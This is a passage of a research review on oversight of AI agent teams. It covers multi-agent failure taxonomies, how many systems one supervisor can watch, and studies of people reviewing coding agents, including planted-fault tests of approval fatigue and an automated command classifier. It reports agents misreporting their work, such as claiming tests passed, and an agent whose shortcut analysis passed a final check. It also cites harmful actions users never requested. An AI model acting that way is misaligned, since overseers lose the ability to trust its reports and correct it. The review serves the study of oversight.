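Companies increasingly divide a task among several AI agents, so that one might plan, another write code and a third check the result. The largest collection of failures in such teams comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They assembled 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. From a close reading of 150 traces they developed a list of 14 ways to fail, known as MAST, in three categories:

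| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores part of its task or repeats finished steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent lacks information and carries on without asking |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent approves a wrong result |

These figures are shares of the failures found, not the rates at which teams fail. A language model assigned most of the labels, and the agents used models that are now old.

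The figures probably overstate how many failures are joint, because MAST also counts many errors that an agent working alone can make, such as ignoring an instruction or repeating itself. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, lists repeated steps as 15.7 per cent of failures. The two failures that most clearly require a second agent are much rarer. Withholding information accounts for 0.8 per cent and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 per cent.

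The same paper applied MAST to runs with newer models and found that incorrect verification best separated the failed runs from the successful ones. This makes sense because a team can recover from a mistake that its checker catches. Incorrect verification is also hard for a supervisor to notice, because a check that misses a mistake looks like one that correctly passes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any clear error signal.

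Cemri and colleagues also based MAST on teams whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would. Some of the failures in MAST can't occur in these teams, but other failures that MAST doesn't include can, such as when the team never discovers that one of its agents has a needed capability. A company that has fixed the failures in its internal team may therefore see new ones when its agents start to deal with a supplier's.

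### Small errors in a long chain

Even agents that coordinate perfectly can produce a poor joint result if each adds a small chance of error. Suppose a job passes through *n* steps, each step is done correctly with probability *r*, and a single error ruins the job. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the job succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
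|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If each step of a 20-step job goes right 99 per cent of the time, nearly one job in five goes wrong. A supervisor who checks 50 outputs from any single step will probably find no errors, and could correctly conclude that the step works well. Finished jobs are harder to check, but checking ten of them would give her an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

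The true figure could be higher or lower if these assumptions are wrong. If later agents repair 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, the success rate over 20 steps rises from 82 to 96 per cent. If errors cluster in a few difficult jobs instead of falling at random, fewer jobs fail, though each failed job contains more errors. But an early error can mislead every agent after it. Reid and colleagues note that this is a particular problem in long-range planning, where nobody has a correct plan to compare with.

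*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents produced a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Anyone who read only the final answer would have seen no sign that this check was missing.

### Why agreement can mean little

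Having several agents do the same work and comparing their answers is a very effective way to catch errors if those errors are independent. Reid and colleagues give two reasons why they may not be. The first is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models can share a weakness and all go wrong on the same input. The second is conformity bias, in which agents that see each other's answers can reinforce a mistake instead of evaluating it independently.

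Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, they share a blind spot that makes all three wrong on 5 per cent of questions, and their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
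| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |

A supervisor who tests the agents one at a time gets identical results for both versions. She can see the difference only by giving all three the same questions and checking whether they fail on the same ones. Until then, unanimous answers look like the safest to approve without checking, but if the agents share the blind spot, those answers are more than 40 times as likely to be wrong as she would think.

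The 5 per cent here is invented, and the real figure will depend on the models and the task. Using different models should reduce shared blind spots, but it won't prevent conformity if the agents then discuss their answers. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a correct minority view disappeared as the agents criticised each other's estimates. A supervisor who saw only the final consensus would not have known that the agents had disagreed, which was the most useful piece of evidence.

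### Which agent was at fault?

When people notice that a team of agents has failed, they have to work out what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts mark the agent and step responsible for each failure. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step at which the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly and the rest of the run had followed correctly from there.

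The experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating the logs, about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own annotations. If an agent had searched the web, for instance, the experts had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to do the same job. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

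Even that average overstates accuracy in practice, because in half of the tests the model had the correct answer to the original task, which a supervisor usually doesn't have. Without the answer, the step-by-step method found the decisive error in 15 per cent of the logs from automatically generated teams, while picking a step at random would have found it in 19 per cent. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step with the error fell to nearly zero.

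All three methods often got individual cases wrong, but over many logs from one team they correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a developer could use them to decide where to start. Newer models may do better, although the two reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, offered no consistent improvement. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews the methods developed since. Most of them still work from the record of steps and don't explicitly use a map of which agents communicate with which.

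There may not always be a single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree because the agents depend on each other. The study therefore collected several experts' judgements of each log, with their reasons, and did not force a consensus. The fly book shows why this is sensible. A change to either seller's rule would have stopped the price from climbing, so both programs were at fault in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Their tie-break would blame whichever program happened to change its price first.

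## How many automated systems can one person watch?

Experts spent about 27 minutes on each failed run working out which AI agent caused the failure, and they had nothing else to watch. Most supervisors have other systems to watch at the same time, because automation saves little labour unless one person can look after several machines. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers proposed a formula for how many machines one person can supervise.

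### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. Together they determine the share of her time that one robot takes up:

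attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is 1 divided by that share, which simplifies to

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can safely run alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. One supervisor can handle seven such robots, because while the first runs for 30 minutes, she can spend 5 minutes on each of the other six and return just as the first needs attention again.

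Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the number to 13. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times aren't independent. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run alone for much longer, yet the orders could take so long to write that the supervisor has less free time. Slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time but usually doesn't get more work done.

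### Eighteen robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out* (2004) by giving each participant 18 simulated robots, more than they thought anyone could use, and counting how many of the robots were making progress at any moment. They decided against the more obvious test, giving people more and more robots until their results stopped improving, because it needs many runs at every fleet size.

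The robots had to find ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. Participants steered each robot by dragging its goal across the screen. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots could get round small ones, and planning robots could see a short distance ahead and choose a path. Eight people took part in each competition, and the fastest won cash prizes.

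| Type of robot | Average number active, 35% obstacles | Average number active, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Similar people could therefore handle between one and nine robots, depending on the robots and the maze. In the harder maze, a smaller screen that forced participants to scroll cut the number of active planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

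To check the formula, Olsen and Wood measured how long a robot kept making progress after each command and divided this by the number of active robots. By the formula, the result is the interaction time, which should be the same for all three types of robot because their controls were identical. The three results matched within the margin of error in both mazes. The formula fit less well with the smaller screen, where the simple robots took noticeably more effort than the others.

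These figures don't show how performance would differ between fleets of 5, 10 and 18, and having 18 robots on the screen was itself a burden. They also come from people competing for money. In earlier sessions with ordinary payment, many participants kept fewer robots going than they evidently could, which is closer to how people normally work.

### Why the formula promises too much

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone and timing it until it got stuck. The figures were much too high. Participants often stepped in early because they saw a dead end coming, or gave the robot short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

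Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and that limit gets harder to reach as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

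In the example above, a supervisor who believes the safe limit is 10 minutes will handle three robots instead of seven. One who believes it is 60 minutes will take on 13. She visits each robot every 65 minutes, but it does acceptable work for only 35 of those, so on average seven are doing acceptable work at any moment, the same number as if she had judged the limit correctly. The other six have run past their safe limit, but her employer may well be pleased to see one person running 13 robots.

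The formula also assumes that the robots need her one at a time. If the 30 and 5 minutes are only averages, and both vary at random in the way that queueing theory usually assumes, several robots will sometimes need her at once. On average, about five of the seven would be running and the other two would be waiting for her or getting her help. She would still be idle for almost a fifth of the time, so an employer who looked only at her idle time might give her an eighth robot.

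Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because it includes reviewing them all to choose the next one and recalling what that one was doing. If this review adds 15 seconds per robot to each 5-minute visit, the supervisor can handle five robots instead of seven.

### Knowing which one needs attention

In the maze, no robot crashed or malfunctioned, and a robot that needed help stopped moving, so the participants could see which ones were stuck. A silent failure gives no such sign. If one of the seven systems in the example develops a silent fault at a random point in its 30 unattended minutes, 15 minutes will pass on average before the supervisor looks at that system. She may then miss the fault because the system appears to be working.

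An obvious answer is to add another automated system that directs the person's attention. Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people's ability to detect failures, using 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft on course to conflict or nearly conflict, and left people to separate them. A more advanced kind resolved the conflicts itself. Participants had one or both, and the automation failed once.

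| Automation provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | – |
| Both | Resolver only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 percentage points more |

A working highlighter helped people catch the resolver's failure, and catch it 23.6 seconds faster on average. But when the highlighter failed too, they did worse than people who had never had one, apparently because they had come to rely on it to know where to look.

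The bottom row fits poorly with Wickens's claim that more automation leads to worse performance when it fails, because people missed the simpler aid's failure most often. The result makes sense if the main danger is losing the signal that directs attention. A supervisor of many systems depends most on that signal. She might glance at a single machine even when its alarm is quiet, but with 50 machines she has little choice except to look where an alarm sounds.

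### Seven systems, 21 pairs

Fan-out also assumes that each system can be judged separately, so it doesn't account for coordination failures, such as two pricing programs driving each other's prices up. To find these failures, the supervisor may have to compare systems with each other, and *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Systems | Neglect time needed, at 5 minutes of attention each | Pairs | Time to compare every pair, at 1 minute each |
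|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 minutes | 21 | 21 minutes |
| 13 | 60 minutes | 78 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 50 | 4 hours 5 minutes | 1,225 | 20 hours 25 minutes |

If engineers made each system able to run alone for about eight times as long, one person could, according to the formula, supervise 50 systems instead of seven. But the number of pairs of systems would rise 58-fold. Even with seven systems, the supervisor would have to take the 21 minutes from other work, because their schedule was already full.

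The number of pairs often overstates the supervisor's work, because most pairs may not need comparing. If 50 programs work in a line, each passing its result to the next, there are only 49 direct links. A single overall figure, such as total unsold stock in the invented warehouse, can also reveal some joint failures without any comparison. But the number of pairs can be too low, because some failures occur only when three or more systems interact, and 50 systems form 19,600 groups of three. Systems can affect each other through a shared database or market that isn't on anyone's diagram, so the supervisor can safely ignore a pair only if she knows that the two systems don't interact.

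### One bad aid among several good ones

A person supervising many systems also needs to judge each one separately. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people do this. Their 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall judgement (system-wide trust) rather than judge each aid by its own record (component-specific trust).

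With only two gauges, the worse aid made up half of the system, so it was bound to affect people's impression of the whole. Later experiments used more gauges, so the worse aid made up a smaller share. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes one by Rice and Geels with four gauges and one by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark with eight, and the effect persisted in both. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) also reports an experiment with eight gauges, in which seven aids were perfect and one was right 70 per cent of the time. The unreliable aid's errors made people less willing both to act on the good aids' warnings and to assume all was well when those aids were silent. Misses, which are harder to notice than false alarms,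 did less of this damage.

These results suggest that people check the good aids more than they need to, but trusting the bad aid too much may be the bigger problem. If people averaged the eight aids, they would treat each as about 96 per cent reliable, and so expect the bad one to be wrong 4 per cent of the time instead of 30. Among 50 aids, the average would be 99.4 per cent, and they would expect the bad one to be wrong only 0.6 per cent of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because in most of these studies people trusted the faulty aid less than the others, though they didn't fully distinguish between them.

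The effect does not appear in every study, either. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust in one faulty subsystem fell without affecting trust in the other two. In the paper's own experiment, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. All four controls worked perfectly at first, and then one dropped to 60 per cent reliability. When a single voice assistant ran all four rooms, the students' trust in every room's control changed. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty one.

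But in both groups, the students cut back their use of only the faulty control, even though their reported loss of trust spread further. The task was easy, though, and an assistant announced after every trial whether it had worked, so the students hardly had to work out which control was at fault.

It can be reasonable to distrust one system because another has failed. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them, chosen at random, that the oxygen masks had dropped by accident. Those people trusted the autopilot and the landing gear less than the rest, who imagined a normal flight. The same airline maintains all of these devices, so a passenger might reasonably wonder what else it has neglected, though Rice and colleagues treat the result as contagion between unrelated devices. If two AI agents run on the same model, an error by one is also evidence about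 the other. A supervisor should distrust every system that the likely cause of a fault could affect, so she has to know what the systems have in common.

### Would a second supervisor help?

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to point out, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. The second person seems to have added little or nothing. By comparison, if two people check independently and each misses 40 per cent of failures, both should miss only 16 per cent.

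Perhaps each crew member relied on the other, or both relied on the same automated display, as three AI agents can all miss the same problem. The comparison alone doesn't show which. Either explanation would fit Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, where three qualified pilots missed the same falling airspeed.

Some participants had training about automation bias. The training reduced errors from following wrong instructions, but not failures to notice what the automation had left out. When a system fails silently, supervisors need more help with the second kind of error, because nothing prompts them to look.

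A second supervisor could instead take over half of the systems. This should help with ordinary faults, because each person has fewer systems to visit. But failures that involve systems from both halves can go unnoticed. If two people split 50 systems equally, each has 300 pairs among her own 25, and the other 625 pairs have one system on each side. Those 625 are more than half of all the pairs, and neither supervisor would be responsible for watching how they interact unless someone assigned that job.

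### Oversight saturation

AI agents add a further difficulty, because their supervisors often give approvals instead of instructions. In their 2026 framework for multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more activity than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output and lose their understanding of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills needed to judge the work. All this can happen long before a failure gets past them.

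Fan-out helps explain why saturation could be so hard to see. Suppose an agent works for 4 minutes, then waits for an approval that takes 2 minutes to consider properly. One person can supervise three such agents. If her employer gives her 12 and she keeps taking 2 minutes, a queue builds up and her overload is obvious. But if she cuts each review to 22 seconds, all 12 agents run without delay. Her fan-out appears to have quadrupled, but she has stopped reading most of what she approves. She is still overloaded, but no agents stand idle as the robots did in the maze.

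Reid and colleagues base this argument on research about automation bias and fatigue in other settings, and they don't report how many errors people miss as the number of agents grows. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload but don't give a figure. They do describe a test that could supply one. It adds known errors to the approval queue, then compares what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. Repeating the test with 3, 6 and 12 agents per person would show where saturation begins. Researchers have already begun to study the simpler question of how carefully people review the work of even one or two agents.

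## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers were among the first to hand long tasks to AI agents and researchers can check whether code is correct. Typically, a programmer describes a task, the agent writes the code, and the programmer decides whether to accept it. People often accept faulty code after checking it, and are almost as confident in it as in correct code.

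### Code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people using a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would produce. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the test did not catch.

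Participants' code had to pass a test before they could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the test covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. One task was to add up what each member of a club owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a $20 charge and a $20 refund would have seen a balance of $20 instead of zero.

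Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got, which shows where the 43 unsuccessful ones stopped:

| Where the review stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
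| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Only six of these failures look like plain neglect. In the largest group, people did check, but in a way that was unlikely to reveal the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Telling them to check more often would probably have achieved little, because they needed to work out what could be wrong.

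The task description listed all the requirements, so a perfect observer would have caught every defect. But the defects varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, while only one fixed the code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

It's also hard to say whether people would do better or worse at work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, and frequent failures kept people alert in the flight-simulator experiments. But nothing bad happened if participants missed a defect, and one said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

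### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had left the silent defect in place, they answered 4 or 5.

Participants' confidence hardly changed when their code was wrong. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. High confidence was still reasonable overall if they got nearly all the other tasks right, since about four in five of their solutions would then have been correct. In Lee and See's terms, their trust may have been fairly well calibrated on average, but its resolution was very poor.

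People can feel vigilant because they have read the code, run it and seen it pass, even if they haven't made the checks that would expose a fault. Participants had some idea of how hard they had looked. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't measurably more thorough than those who gave themselves lower ones.

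Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the difference must be repair time. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 per cent against 43). They may have been reading or thinking, which an employer who measures supervision by activity would mistake for idleness. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would miss a defect.

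Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often the right ones, and they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases, up from 31 per cent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

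### Does a visible failure make people look harder?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people look more closely and that a single success can undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases come from six people, though the gap remained when they adjusted for task difficulty.

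The silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round give another reason for doubt. Participants fixed about 39 per cent of them. If a failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, those who had a correct task between the failure and the defect should have fixed about the same share, or four defects out of 11, but they fixed only one. A success after a failure may make people more trusting than they were to begin with, but chance, or something about those six people, is at least as likely an explanation. The 50 per cent fixed straight after a failure also isn't much higher than 39 per cent.

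### Approving 97 requests in 100

The participants in that experiment judged finished code, but many agents also ask for permission as they work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", which is similar to the reflexive approval that Reid and colleagues warn about.

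*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because an ideal supervisor would also approve 97 per cent if only three commands in 100 deserved a refusal. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But plans are easier to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe one because they want something else.

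A planted fault is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this overlap:

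| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding a person who clicks through requests would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published this test to justify making automatic approval the default, and the comparison favours the classifier in two ways. First, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. Second, the comparison leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the same sessions. Even with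 these two caveats, the testers' score of 13.6 per cent suggests poor supervision.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps to suit the job.

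### Careless, or choosing when to step in?

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

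The rise in automatic approval could mean that users grow careless as the agent proves reliable. Or it could mean that they change their strategy, and stop approving each step so that they can watch the whole and intervene when they need to. These explanations predict different things:

| What a researcher could measure | If users grow careless | If users change strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults that users catch in time | Fewer with experience | At least as many with experience |
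| What prompts users to interrupt | Mostly obvious trouble, such as a crash or a long delay | Also subtle signs, such as an edit to an unrelated file |
| When users interrupt | Whenever they happen to notice something | More often when the work is risky |

Anthropic favours a change of strategy as the explanation, and sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". But careless users might interrupt more too, because once they have turned approvals off, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are enthusiasts, who may have worked differently from the start.

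The reasons users interrupt agents don't settle how well they supervise them. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they were following the work. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some of these problems are hard to miss even without close supervision. More importantly, interruptions only reflect the problems that users noticed. To find out what users miss, researchers would have to plant the same faults in the sessions of new and experienced users.

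Both explanations could be partly true. It is sensible to stop approving every command individually if hardly anyone reads the fiftieth request. But people who step in only when something looks wrong will miss faults that look fine, such as the silent defects in the Python tasks.

### The failures developers complain about

Records of real work have the same limitation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for mismatches between what the developer wanted and what the agent did, and found 16,118. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of these mismatches. In 23 per cent, it misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test had passed when the developer's next message showed otherwise.

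In about 90 per cent of the mismatches, the developer lost only effort and trust. Most conversations don't show whether the problem was solved. In 91 per cent of those that do, the agent fixed it after the developer complained, and in only 3 per cent did the agent correct itself unprompted.

Tang and colleagues counted a mismatch only if the developer objected to it, which largely guarantees that developers will appear in these figures as the ones who catch agents' mistakes. Errors that an agent found and fixed before anyone complained wouldn't normally count, nor would defects that the developer never noticed. Tang and colleagues can therefore describe the failures that come to light, but not what share of all failures they make up.

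The same limit affects the study's comparison of two ways of working. It found about 13 mismatches per 100 developer messages in code editors, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, and about five with command-line agents, which often get larger jobs to do alone. Command-line agents might make fewer mistakes, or developers might notice fewer of them. The second possibility is worrying because, when command-line agents did cause damage, it was more likely to reach something outside the project, such as an online service (8 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent for agents in code editors).

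### The right number by the wrong method

Faults that nobody would complain about are found only if someone checks the agent's steps. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team in a computational biology laboratory that did this while testing how well agents handle routine analysis. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group.

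The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and in ordinary research there would be no correct answer to compare it with.

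Another error was harder to see. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger errors by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, as a walking fly's do. But the plotted legs can still alternate when the labels are off by one frame, so even someone who read the graph perfectly could miss the error.

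Reading the whole record of what agents did is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A scientist could instead prescribe the method, but would then have to do much of the thinking the agent was supposed to take over. The laboratory team argued about this when they wrote their tests, because a short prompt left the method to the agent but a long one risked giving it the solution.

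These cases come from one laboratory, from people whose job was to look for failures. They show what kinds of faults a check of the final answer can miss, but not how often scientists miss them when using agents in their daily work.

### Does supervision wear away the skill it needs?

To recognise that averaging one fly is wrong, a supervisor has to know how to do the analysis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people lose this kind of knowledge by using agents, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument extends Bainbridge's point about control-room operators whose manual skills fade:

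1. Supervisors need expertise in the task, critical judgement and a grasp of what the agent is doing.
2. People maintain these by doing the work, and an agent leaves them less of it to do.
3. They therefore become worse at supervising, and approve more of what they don't understand.
4. If developers then treat those approvals as signs of good work and train agents on them, the agents learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

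Mitchell and colleagues offer no new data, so each step of their argument depends on other evidence. The Python experiment gives some support to the claim that supervision requires expertise. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. This pattern is what one would expect, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

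The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

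The study compared about three months before AI was introduced with three months after, so if the doctors lost skill, they lost it remarkably fast. Critics pointed out that the doctors were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies compared with 795 in the earlier one. The two periods also involved different patients, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors may have become hurried, or got used to having the AI direct their attention, without losing any ability. The study also measured only how well they did the task alone, so it doesn't show how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

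The Python experiment comes closer to testing the whole argument but doesn't support it. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were neither better nor worse at finding silent defects than people who rarely did, which also counts against the hope that practice with agents makes people better supervisors. The evidence isn't strong, because the experiment had 36 participants and didn't measure how their skills had changed. A proper test would follow programmers for a year or more and regularly measure both how well they code alone and how many planted defects they catch.

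The last step, in which careless approvals make the agents worse, is even more speculative. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of mismatches over time, as we would expect if this were happening. But that share could have grown just because other errors became rarer, and agents' coding errors did fall as a share of the total.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

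### Several agents and slow decline

None of these studies tested whether people notice that several agents are failing together, or that one agent is slowly getting worse. The Python experiment used one agent and defects that were present from the start. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. Tang and colleagues collected some sessions in which agents passed work to other agents, but they merged each helper's output with that of the agent in charge, so a coordination failure would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Passi and Singh's example of five agents illustrates how much there is to read but doesn't measure how well anyone read it.

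Tang and colleagues did track a gradual change, though in the opposite direction. Between February 2025 and April 2026, mismatches became less common relative to the number of messages developers sent. This is probably mainly because agents improved a great deal in that time. But the recorded rate would also have fallen if developers had gradually stopped looking for mismatches.

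## Why do organisations see warning signs and carry on?

Most of the supervisors described so far missed a fault or didn't recognise it. But sometimes people notice a problem, report it and discuss it in meetings, and their organisation carries on anyway. The best-known study of how this happens is about NASA, the US space agency, which lost two space shuttles to problems its engineers had known about for years.

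### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers examined the boosters after each flight, and since 1981 they had sometimes found that gas had eroded an O-ring.

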